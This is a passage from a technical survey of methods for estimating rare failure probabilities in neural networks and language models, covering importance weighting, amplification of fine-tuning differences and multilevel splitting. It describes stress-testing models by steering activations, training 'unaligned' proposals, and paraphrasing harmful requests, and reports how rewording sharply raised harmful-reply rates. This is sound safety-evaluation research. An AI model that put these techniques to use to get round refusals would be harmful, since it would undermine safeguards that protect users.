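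If the last layer checks whether a value exceeds a threshold, its mean output is the probability that it does. Wu and colleagues tested this with a threshold of 3 on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, including the threshold layer, and tracked cumulants up to third order. The method used about as much compute as 5,695 plain samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of roughly 2 in a million, a hundred times lower than one in 5,695. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to match that error. The method kept its lead until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. Below that, no method was much better than estimating zero.

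The comparison also helps explain why GLD does so poorly. Fitting a Gaussian to sampled values was less accurate than a version that also measured their skew, and most of the Gaussian fit's error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Cumulant propagation was better than both because it computed the skew more accurately than sampling could.

For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs less computation than plain sampling by a factor equal to the network's width, under some conditions on the target accuracy and the nonlinear function. But the error grows with depth. With eight hidden layers of 256 units, the version that tracks fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The comparison also counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports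 that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

The largest difference between the random networks in this work and language models is that language models are trained. In a random network, departures from a Gaussian are small and follow a predictable pattern, so a few cumulants capture most of them. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and the method does not identify which ones to track. Wu and colleagues conjecture that an analytic method can match any sampling method, given a record of how the network was trained. If they are right, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

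So far there is little evidence for this beyond random networks. The Alignment Research Center has opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve its estimates for random networks with eight hidden layers. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that trained networks are difficult even when tiny. Its *AlgZoo* describes a collection of small trained models, one with 432 parameters, and says that matching the accuracy of random sampling on most of the larger ones would be a major breakthrough.

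## Importance weighting over replies

Importance weighting can also estimate how often a model's randomly sampled replies to a fixed prompt fail. A second model that fails more often, called the proposal, then generates the replies.

The model under test, called the target here, assigns an exact probability to every possible reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the proposal has the same vocabulary, the importance weight of a reply y with L tokens is

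w(y) = ∏ p(yₜ | prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | prompt, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

where the product runs over the L tokens, p is the target and q the proposal. The failure probability is then the average of w(y)·F(y) over replies drawn from q, as in the general estimator.

Small differences between the two models compound over the length of a reply. If the proposal makes every token of a 200-token reply 2% more likely than the target does, the reply's weight is 1.02⁻²⁰⁰, or about 1/50. If it makes every token 2% less likely, the weight is about 57. The weights of two replies can therefore differ by a factor of about 3,000 even when the models' probabilities for each token differ by only 2%.

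### How many replies it takes

The number of replies needed depends on the divergence between the ideal proposal q* and the proposal actually used. Here q* is the target restricted to its failing replies, and the divergence is

D = average of ln( q*(y)/q(y) ) over replies y drawn from q*

D is measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that an accurate estimate of a rare probability takes about exp(D) samples, provided ln(q*/q) doesn't vary too much around its average. With far fewer samples, the estimate will very probably be too low.

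The divergence adds up over the tokens in a reply. At 0.05 nats per token, it reaches 10 nats for a 200-token reply, so importance weighting needs about exp(10), or 22,000, replies.

| Reply length | 0.01 nats per token | 0.05 nats per token | 0.1 nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 2 | 12 | 150 |
| 200 tokens | 7 | 22,000 | 490 million |
| 1,000 tokens | 22,000 | 5 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁴³ |

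Estimates start to become usable at these figures, but reaching a 10% relative error takes many more replies. For plain sampling, D is ln(1/P), so the rule gives 1/P, which is the number of replies that produces one failure on average. A proposal with a divergence of 10 nats therefore needs about 1/45 as many replies as plain sampling if P is 10⁻⁶, but more replies if P is 10⁻⁴.

A difference as small as 0.05 nats per token can make the estimate far too low. Suppose the proposal always fails, but at each of 200 positions it chooses evenly between two words, while the target's failing replies use the first word 65.7% of the time, which gives a difference of that size. The expected weight is P, but a typical reply from this proposal has a weight of about P/30,000. Nearly all of the expected weight comes from rare replies with very large weights, so an estimate from 100 replies is usually below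 a tenth of P.

The relative-error formula from the last section is even more pessimistic here, giving about 150 million replies for a relative error of 100%, because it squares the weights and so depends heavily on the largest ones. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the average squared error can be infinite even when D is finite. The exponential rule better predicts when a typical run will succeed, though even then there is a long tail of possible overestimates.

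D has two parts:

D = ln(1/r) + D′

where r is the proposal's own failure rate and D′ is the divergence between the target's failing replies and the proposal's failing replies. A proposal that fails half the time has a first term of only 0.7 nats. Beyond that point, making it fail more often hardly helps, and any further saving has to come from making its failures resemble the target's.

### A proposal built from the target

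In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build the proposal by shifting the target model's activations while it writes. This makes the model fail more often without retraining, and a strength setting controls the size of the shift. The altered model still writes much like the target, but the difference between them over a whole reply can be too large for stable weights, so the researchers reduce it in two ways.

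The first is mixing, which makes the proposal's probabilities at each token a weighted average of the altered model's and the target's, with a share α for the target. This limits each token's ratio to 1/α, but with α = 0.5 the weight of a 200-token reply could still reach 2²⁰⁰. A defensive mixture of whole replies would give stronger protection because it would limit the weight of the reply itself.

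The second is switching, where the altered model writes the first few tokens and the target writes the rest. After the switch every ratio is 1, so the weight depends only on the opening. At 0.05 nats per token, an opening of 20 tokens contributes 1 nat, however long the reply is. Switching works well if the opening words largely decide whether the model refuses. It helps much less with failures that arise late in a reply, because the target is writing by then and produces them as rarely as it normally does.

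Angell and colleagues choose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point with the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw pilot replies, with randomly chosen settings for each one, and have the judge mark them.
2. For each combination of settings, add up w(y)·F(y)·ln q(y) over the pilot replies, where q is the proposal with those settings and w corrects for how the pilot was drawn.
3. Use the combination with the highest total.

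The chosen combination minimises an estimate of D, the exponent in the sample-size rule. Comparing the combinations requires forward passes over the pilot replies but no new replies. The pilot must contain some failures. Angell and colleagues used a tenth of their prompts for the pilot and then applied one combination to all the prompts, so the proposal may suit some prompts poorly.

#### What repeated sampling found

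The main experiment used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, with no wording designed to get around refusals. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 replies per request at temperature 1 from each of five models. A fine-tuned judge scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful reply:

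| Model | One reply at temperature 0 | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could explain part of this increase, but Olmo's result limits how much. If false alarms are spread evenly over requests, a rate above about 2 per 100,000 replies would have pushed Olmo above 17.9%. The judge may make more mistakes on other models' replies, but if the rate is similar for Llama-3.1-8B, most of that model's increase would be real.

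#### How much sampling it saves

Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies with weighting. Most of their estimates from 500 to 1,000 weighted replies per request agreed with the results of the 10,000 plain replies. For example, they estimated probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 weighted replies, although 500 plain replies would include a failure only 5% of the time.

The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures, where the method matters most. One failure in 10,000 replies has a Wilson interval from 0.002% to 0.057%, so the reference value could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The comparison also excluded requests with no failures among the 10,000, which biases the remaining reference values upwards. A request with P = 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is included, its reference value is at least ten times too high. Estimates far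 below 10⁻⁴ have no reference value.

Importance weighting reduces the number of replies needed, but each reply needs probabilities from two models. For the 36-TFLOP chat trial in the section on costs, this adds about 4 TFLOPs, or a tenth. If the judge took very little compute, it would roughly double the total.

The method also worked on ordinary prompts for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts). Angell and colleagues tested each failure with 20 leading questions and two models. Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer.

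### Rewording and unseen prompts

Estimates that need less compute make it practical to measure how a failure probability changes with the wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without asking it to make them more effective. The estimated probabilities often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading prejudice, the estimated failure probability for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of the 25 paraphrases.

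Some of these ratios are probably exaggerated, because a proposal that misses some kinds of failure gives estimates that are too low. Another original wording has an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling. But the effect is real. In a separate check on 100 requests with 100 plain replies each, Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful reply for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

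So an estimate for one wording says little about the next user's wording, and a developer needs a forecast over many prompts. If a fraction S of prompts have a failure probability above some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

1 − (1 − S)ⁿ

Angell and colleagues estimated S from a random 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions closely followed the results at several thresholds, though the paper shows this only in a graph and does not quantify the error.

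This test was fairly easy because each request had 25 paraphrases, so a random split almost certainly put some paraphrases of every request in both groups. It shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings of familiar requests, but new kinds of request are harder. The formula also gives a probability of zero for exceeding any threshold that no measured prompt exceeds. Estimating the probability for those thresholds requires the extreme-value extrapolation of Jones and colleagues. Weighted estimates could reduce the compute this takes enough to make it practical for failures broader than one specified output.

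### Training the proposal to cover more failures

If failures are much rarer than 10⁻⁴, a pilot may not contain enough of them to choose good settings. A more aggressive proposal produces more failures, but they may be of only one kind if the proposal gives the other kinds too little probability. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

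Their method trains a copy of the target to be the proposal. Each round works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of replies from the current proposal.
2. Adjust its parameters to raise a surrogate score, which indicates movement towards the failure, minus a penalty for departing from the target.
3. Strengthen the penalty if the effective sample size is below a chosen level, and weaken it if it is above.

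After the last round, the estimate is computed from fresh replies sampled from the trained proposal. The surrogate lets training start before any failure has occurred, and it doesn't have to match the failure exactly. If it also rewards some harmless replies, the proposal wastes samples on them. But if it ignores some kinds of failure, the proposal may never produce them, and the penalty can't restore them.

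The penalty is the divergence of the proposal from the target, summed over tokens. It keeps the proposal from concentrating on the few failing replies that are easiest to find. When a fixed penalty was too weak, the proposal collapsed onto those replies and the estimated probability was far too low; when it was too strong, the proposal produced too few failures. Adjusting the penalty during training avoided both problems. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a high effective sample size still doesn't prove full coverage.

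The tests covered 319 events, using GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with about 2.6 billion. In most tests, the "failure" was the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in the reply. This kind of failure allows a precise check even when its probability is as low as 10⁻⁹. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to the word appearing next. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears gives an unbiased estimate from every reply, including those that never contain the word.

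For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token replies from GPT-2, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 replies to get within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the trained proposal used about 950 times less computation. With 128 replies per estimate, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ were within about a factor of 15 of the true value.

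Training the proposal takes too much computation to be worthwhile for more common failures. For single words, training used 38,400 replies per event. In a test where three words had to appear in a given order, with P = 10⁻⁴, the trained proposal needed 113 times fewer replies than plain sampling but more than twice as much total computation. At P = 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, it used 35 times less computation than plain sampling. When the words could appear in any order, it used at most 11 times less computation, because the proposal had to cover more ways for the event to happen.

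These results don't show that the method would work as well for harmful replies. A word's probability is an almost ideal surrogate for its appearance, but a harmful plan or a subtle factual error has no such obvious score. The results also cover only replies of at most 50 tokens. Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method directly with that of Angell and colleagues, which needs examples of the failure. They did test a version of their own method that changed only activations, and it lost its advantage faster as they required greater accuracy.

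### Using what fine-tuning changed

A developer who has fine-tuned a model to make a failure rarer can use that change to make the failure common again. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses this to estimate failure rates from at most a few hundred observed failures.

Their method compares the model before fine-tuning, M, with the model after it, N. It defines a family of models whose next-token probabilities satisfy

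ln p_a = ln p_M + a·(ln p_M − ln p_N) − constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting a to −1 gives N and setting it to 0 gives M, while positive values push further in the direction away from fine-tuning. ALE then works in three stages:

1. **Amplify:** raise a until failures become common.
2. **Locate:** measure how far the replies diverge from M at each value of a, which requires no judging. Use these measurements to choose a value a* just before the failure rate starts to level off.
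3. **Estimate:** draw and judge 1,024 replies at a*, and extend the failure rate back to M and N along a straight line in ln P.

A line normally needs measurements at two or more values of a, but here the token probabilities supply its slope. For each failing reply, they show how fast its log-probability rises with a, and the average of these rates over the failing replies is the slope of ln P at a*. Calling it g, the estimate for another value b is

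ln P(b) ≈ ln P(a*) + (b − a*)·g

In one test, 124 of 1,024 replies (12%) failed at a* = 4.5. If g were 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model at −1 would be 0.12·exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000. If g were 1.3, the estimate would be three times as large. The estimate therefore depends on an accurate slope, and it also depends on the line staying straight from 4.5 to −1.

The same 1,024 replies also give an ordinary importance-weighted estimate. This estimate doesn't rely on a straight line, but it requires the amplified model to produce the right kinds of failure. Reichherzer and colleagues report the estimate from the line and use the weighted one as a cross-check.

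They tested ALE on versions of Qwen3-8B that write short pieces of code. In one task, a function should take the same time to compare two secret tokens whatever they contain, so a plain equality test counts as a failure because its running time can reveal information. Of ALE's estimates for 41 failure rates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, including some for probabilities of only a few in 100,000. The test included only rates with at least five failures in the direct count, so it did not measure ALE's accuracy on rarer failures.

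On complete functions, the two kinds of estimate failed in different places. Coverage in this table is the share of the failures in the direct count whose program also appeared among the amplified failures:

| Coverage | Failure rate by direct count | Line estimate ÷ direct count | Weighted estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00012 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 12% | 0.00008 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
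| 61% | 0.0011 | 1.26 | 4.56 |
| 90% | 0.0039 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 97% | 0.00019 | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 100% | 0.0072 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the weighted estimate is 77 times too low, and its 95% interval runs only from 0.008 to 0.02 times the direct count. The invented example has the same problem, because its proposal never reaches half of the failing region. The line did much better in the first row because it doesn't need the same failures to appear at both ends. When coverage was nearly complete, weighting was usually better, and the line overestimated one rate fivefold. An auditor can't calculate the coverage without the direct count, but a large gap between the two estimates is a warning.

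More amplification can worsen coverage. In a separate test on short expressions, the weighted estimates at three units beyond a* were off by a median factor of 1.33, but one was 283 times too low. At a smaller shift, a single reply had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate, and that reply didn't appear in the new batch.

ALE reduces the number of judged replies more than the total number of replies. On short expressions it used 14,300 judged replies, compared with 56,100 for importance weighting with a cross-entropy pilot. ALE used 50,200 replies in total, including unjudged ones, so it would save little when judging takes few resources. The median error was a factor of 1.36 for ALE and 1.19 for importance weighting. The importance weighting used ALE's family of models instead of altered activations with mixing and switching, so this wasn't a full comparison with Angell and colleagues'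 method.

The line also fails when the amplified failure rate is too high. In one case where 68% of the amplified replies failed, it would have overestimated the two rates by factors of 11 and 71. ALE gives no estimate when more than half of the batch fails, but Reichherzer and colleagues added this rule after collecting the direct counts for that case.

### What access is needed

All three methods need the target's probability for every token of a reply that another model wrote. In practice they need more than that:

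| Method | Access to the model | What guides it to failures | Rarest failures with a reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Weights, to alter activations | Examples of the behaviour and a pilot with failures | About 10⁻⁴ |
| Yang and colleagues | Weights and gradients | A surrogate score | About 10⁻⁹ |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | All next-token probabilities from two versions | A fine-tune that changed the failure rate | A few in 100,000 |

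An outsider testing a hosted model through a service that returns only text can't use any of these proposals. Returning the probabilities of the tokens the model generates isn't enough, because importance weighting needs the hosted model's probabilities for text that the proposal generated. If the service could score supplied text, an outsider could in principle use an open model with the same vocabulary as the proposal. But an unrelated model might easily differ by 0.5 nats per token, or 100 nats over 200 tokens, which is far too much for importance weighting to work. Angell and colleagues leave proposals that need only supplied text and output probabilities to future work.

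Hidden reasoning also makes importance weighting harder, because the weight has to include every token of the chain of thought, even if the judge reads only the final answer. With 10,000 tokens of thinking, the average divergence would have to stay below 0.001 nats per token to keep the total under 10 nats. Angell and colleagues give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations with several turns, but test neither case. For agents, tool outputs don't affect the weight as long as the tools respond in the same way to both models, but everything the model writes between those outputs does.

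Developers have the access to their own models that importance weighting requires, yet published safety tests still mostly count failures. Reichherzer and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1 system card, which reports that a monitor flagged 0.17% of replies to about 100,000 synthetic prompts. Plain sampling works well at that rate. To estimate a failure probability of one in a million, an outside evaluator has to persuade the developer to run the weighted test or use a method that doesn't need token probabilities. Splitting methods such as Weighted Ensemble draw every token from the target model, so they need only a way to continue partial replies and a score that shows which are getting closer to failure.

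## Splitting a rare failure into steps

Splitting estimates a rare failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, each of which takes only a modest number of samples to measure. The samples follow the original distribution, so the method needs no proposal distribution. It requires a graded score of how close each sample is to failing. Kahn and Harris described the idea in 1951 for particle transmission problems, and structural engineers have used a version called subset simulation since 2001.

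Let S(x) be the score of sample x, with failure when S(x) is zero or more. For the triage prompt, S is the logit of "routine" minus the logit of "urgent". Choose levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K, with the last one at zero. A failing sample must be above every level, so

P = Pr[S ≥ L₁] · Pr[S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁] · … · Pr[S ≥ 0 | S ≥ L_(K−1)]

This equation is exact for any choice of levels. The difficulty is in drawing samples that are already above a given level.

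### The algorithm

The usual version, adaptive multilevel splitting, chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N samples, called particles, from the original distribution and score them.
2. Set the level at the score that the best tenth of the particles reach, or at zero if that score is above zero.
3. Record the share of particles at or above the level.
4. Discard the other particles, and copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
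5. Move each copy M times. Each move proposes a small random change, and the particle stays where it is if the change would take it below the level.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

The moves must preserve the original distribution. If a prompt consists of independent random details, such as a patient's age and symptoms, a move can redraw one detail from its original distribution. For Gaussian noise δ, a suitable move is

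δ′ = √(1 − b²)·δ + b·ε

where ε is fresh noise with the same standard deviation and b, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. Other moves need the Metropolis–Hastings acceptance test described for MHIS.

Suppose the noise has standard deviation s and a flat boundary lies at a distance of 6s, so P is one in a billion. If the score measures movement towards the boundary, the levels settle near 1.3s, 2.3s, 3.1s, 3.7s, 4.3s, 4.8s, 5.2s, 5.6s and 6s. A plain sample must land at least 6s towards the boundary in a single draw, while a particle already at 2.3s needs to move only another 0.8s to reach the next level.

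### The cost in the ideal case

With 1,000 particles, ten moves per copy and a tenth surviving each time, a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes nine levels. The first sample takes 1,000 model calls and each of the nine rounds of moves takes 10,000, for a total of 91,000. (The last round doesn't affect the estimate, but it supplies fresh examples of failures.)

In the ideal case, the moved copies are independent draws from the part of the original distribution above the current level. Each share then has a squared relative error of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.009. Squared relative errors add up when independent estimates are multiplied, so the total for nine shares is 0.081 and the relative error is about 28%. Plain sampling needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ calls for the same accuracy.

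More generally, if a share ρ of the particles survives each of K levels,

e² ≈ K·(1 − ρ)/(ρ·N)

With ρ = 0.1 and ten moves, the number of calls for a 10% relative error is:

| Failure probability | Particles | Calls with ideal splitting | Calls with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,700 | 84,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5,400 | 330,000 | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8,100 | 740,000 | 100 billion |
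| 10⁻¹² | 10,800 | 1.3 million | 100 trillion |

Splitting hardly helps when the failure probability is one in a thousand, but the compute it needs grows only with the square of the number of levels. Going from one in a million to one in a billion takes a thousand times as much compute with plain sampling, but only a little over twice as much with splitting. Values of ρ between a tenth and a third work about equally well.

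However, ten moves per level may be far too few. With 1,000, the total in the second row rises to 32 million calls, a third of what plain sampling takes. Each particle's moves also have to run one after another, although the particles can move in parallel.

### What breaks the ideal

Copying particles adds no information until the copies move apart. If the algorithm rejected every move, the 1,000 particles would be copies of 100 originals after one level, ten after two and one after three, and the level could not rise any further. Partial mixing, where the particles move but stay correlated, is harder to notice. If 1,000 correlated particles carry only as much information as 250 independent ones, the relative error doubles to 57%.

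A misleading score can make the early levels discard the points that lead to some failures. Suppose half of the failing region's probability lies where scores rise gradually, and the other half lies in an isolated pocket whose surroundings score no better than average. Once the level rises above the scores of those surroundings, small moves can't reach the pocket because they would have to pass through points below the level. Nearly every run gives half the true probability, so repeated runs agree despite the error. Importance weighting has the same error if its proposal misses half of the failing region. Larger moves can sometimes reach the pocket, and a run with a different score may reveal it.

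Splitting also works only if failures develop in stages. A judge that returns only "pass" or "fail" gives all acceptable replies the same score, so there is no best tenth to keep. Even a graded score would be useless for the model that computes SHA-256, because finding a string that nearly matches the target doesn't help find an input that produces an exact match.

### Splitting inputs to image classifiers

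Webb and colleagues applied adaptive splitting to neural networks. Their particles are inputs drawn uniformly from a permitted region. For image classifiers, the score is the highest logit of any incorrect class minus the logit of the correct class.

The first test of splitting used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could fail and the other 328 could not. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 moves per level, splitting found a failure for all 172 and none for the others. Plain sampling missed eight of the 172, even with 10 billion samples for each property. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds and a plain run about 3 minutes. The two methods gave matching estimates for the more common failures.

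If a property can't fail, the levels get closer to zero without ever reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report a failure probability of zero. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. A reported zero means that the algorithm found no failure before reaching the minimum, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

On handwritten digits, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. Colour images with about four times as many input numbers needed more moves. For the largest network, which had about 2 million parameters, Webb and colleagues used only 300 particles because of memory limits. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for 5 million plain samples. The two methods agreed where plain sampling could measure the probability.

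These probabilities are for uniform noise on every pixel, which few real cameras produce, so they are more useful for comparing networks than for predicting errors in use. Webb and colleagues also say that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more if an adversary chooses the input.

### Splitting activations

Small random moves are harder to define for text than for pixels. GA-AMLS (gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting), the method proposed in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoids the problem by moving activations instead of tokens. The failure is again that a chosen target token has the highest logit:

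1. Record activation vectors from 65,536 random prompts and transform them much as in QLD, so that their coordinates are uncorrelated.
2. Model each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a Gaussian but has heavier tails. Treat the coordinates as independent, and call the combined density π.
3. Start 2,000 particles at recorded vectors, and score each one by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
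4. At each level, discard and copy particles as usual, then propose 900 moves for each one.

The proposed moves are

u′ = u + h·∇ln π(u) + √(2h)·ξ

where u is the transformed vector, h is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The gradient term pulls particles back towards typical activations, and only the rising levels push them towards failure. An acceptance test then corrects for the gradient term and rejects any move below the level.

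On Wu and Hilton's test bed, GA-AMLS avoided many of the zero estimates that token searches produced. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more between targets. Its ranking depends on how the comparison penalises underestimates.

#### Errors from the fitted distribution

Most of the remaining error seems to come from π. Repeated runs on the same token usually agreed to within about 25%. This agreement showed that the sampler was consistent, but not that the estimates were correct, because the errors for different tokens typically varied by factors of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and prompts. In the runs checked for mixing, scores became nearly uncorrelated within tens of moves, so 900 moves should have been plenty.

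The tails of π matter because rare outputs come from unusual activations. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while a Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom, the setting GA-AMLS uses, does so about once in a thousand. In a test on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal prompts, the Gaussian version gave estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 tokens. Errors this large occurred for one token with five degrees of freedom and for none with three, which gives even heavier tails. The choice of distribution made little difference for two other kinds of prompt.

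So the estimated probability is for draws from π, which may include activations that no text can produce. The prompts used to fit π are also mostly gibberish. Even an exact estimate would not give the failure rate that users would see.

#### Is it cheaper than plain sampling?

One estimate on the 2-layer model took about 400 seconds, compared with 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and just over one for QLD. Judging by the paper's operation counts, it used as much computation as roughly 8 million plain forward passes. That many passes would produce about 80 failures on average if P is 10⁻⁵, but fewer than one if P is 10⁻⁷.

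Splitting compares less favorably with plain sampling when there are many target tokens, because it needs a separate estimate for each one, while plain sampling measures them all at once. For 256 tokens, the separate estimates would take as much computation as about 2 billion plain passes, nearly half of the run that Wu and Hilton used to obtain their reference values.

GA-AMLS should compare better on large models, because scoring an activation takes little more than the final matrix multiplication. In an 8-billion-parameter model, scoring takes less than a thousandth of the computation needed to process a 100-token prompt. But the published tests only cover models with up to four layers, and it isn't known whether the same π would fit a large model's activations.

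### Learning a score from examples

Harmful replies have no single target token whose logit could serve as the score. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead learn a score from labelled examples. An encoder converts each sample to a vector, and a formula fitted to the examples measures how close that vector is to known failures. Ordinary splitting then uses this closeness as its score.

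Wang and colleagues first tested five such scores on 100 handwritten digits with random changes. The average failure probability was 0.40%, and all five scores reproduced it closely. An older version of subset simulation gave 0.96%, which they attribute to a badly set threshold. The test shows how much splitting depends on its score and threshold. It doesn't show how well the learned scores handle rare failures, because plain sampling, which provided the reference values, already works well at 0.40%.

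In the language-model test, automated attacks tried to get harmful replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Another model, Llama Guard 3, acted as the judge, and the score was a reply's position along the direction in which the judge's internal vectors varied most. A high score doesn't always mean that the judge considers the reply harmful, so the method applies a correction:

Pr[harmful] = Pr[high score] × precision / recall

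Precision is the share of high-scoring replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that score high. If 0.2% of replies score high, precision is 60% and recall is 75%, the corrected estimate of the share of replies that are harmful is 0.2% × 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.16%.

The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so this doesn't show that the method is accurate to 2.6%.

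The failures were also rare only because the study multiplied the attacks' success rates, which were 5% to 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among users, which was as low as one in 1,000. About 900 plain trials would measure a 10% success rate with a 10% relative error, and that rate could then be multiplied by the assumed share. The correction also requires labelled replies. When Wang and colleagues applied the correction from one type of attack to another, the error was about 42%, and it fell to 2.93% only after they refitted the correction with new labels. An investigator with enough of those labels could count the failures directly, without the correction.

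The result is meant to describe a population of users, but the share of attackers is an assumption. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how users actually behave.

They also prove that, with 95% confidence, the running estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability of reaching the current level, even if the run stops early. The proof requires that the estimated share at each level is not too high on average. It does not limit underestimates, which are more dangerous when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

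### Splitting with access only to outputs

RARETRAP, a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only the text that the tested model returns. Each particle is a list of 200 independent Gaussian numbers, which determines a prompt:

1. Fixed random transformations convert the list into 40 points in the embedding space of another model, called the surrogate. Their average and spread reflect those of the surrogate's real token embeddings.
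2. The nearest token replaces each point, and the 40 tokens form the prompt.
3. The tested model replies, and a formula scores the reply.

Because the underlying numbers are continuous, small random moves are easy to define even though the prompts are discrete.

The study uses two scores computed directly from the output. One is the length of the reply, which counts as a failure at 20,000 tokens. The other measures repetition as 1 − D₂D₃D₄, where Dₙ is the share of n-token sequences in the reply that are distinct, and a score of 0.99 counts as a failure. If a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, so the reply fails.

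For GPT-OSS-20B, with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, a tenth of the first 1,000 replies reached 1,425 tokens. The next set contained only replies at least that long, and 18.2% of them reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.182, or 1.82%.

#### The 200-evaluation estimates

Eshra and colleagues say that RARETRAP can estimate probabilities with as few as 200 evaluations. Those estimates come from plain sampling, because if at least 20 of the first 200 replies fail, the method reports the fraction that failed and stops without splitting. This happened in 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models.

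When failures are rarer, RARETRAP completes an initial sample of 1,000 and adds 900 evaluations per level. Each of the 100 survivors starts a chain of ten states, and the method counts every state instead of moving each copy several times. This saves evaluations, but successive states in a chain are correlated. The tests that used splitting needed 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations.

Splitting saved little for fairly common failures. Even if the 1,900 evaluations for GPT-OSS-20B had produced ideal samples, plain sampling would have needed only about twice as many for the same accuracy. The lowest estimated probability, 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ for replies of at least 6,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6, took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling would have needed about 140,000 to match the 17% relative error that ideal samples would give. Correlation between the samples makes the real saving smaller.

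In four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five RARETRAP runs fell within the plain estimate's 95% interval. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only within the range those comparisons covered.

Tied scores can also cause errors. The formula is based on exactly a tenth of the samples surviving each intermediate level, but many replies can have the same score. If 15% are at or above the level and the formula uses 10%, the estimate for that level is a third too low. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that their current implementation doesn't correct for ties.

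#### Prompts that depend on a surrogate

The result can change greatly with the surrogate. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong replies to 54.5% of prompts when it was its own surrogate, but to only 0.93% when the surrogate was Qwen3-0.6B. Both figures may be accurate, because they refer to different prompt distributions.

Few users would send prompts made by matching random vectors to tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as controlled measures for comparing models, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Using the same surrogate for every model makes these comparisons possible. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimated chance of an overlong reply across the ten open-weight models tested ranged from 0.13% for a recent Nemotron model to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning.

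### Splitting partly written replies

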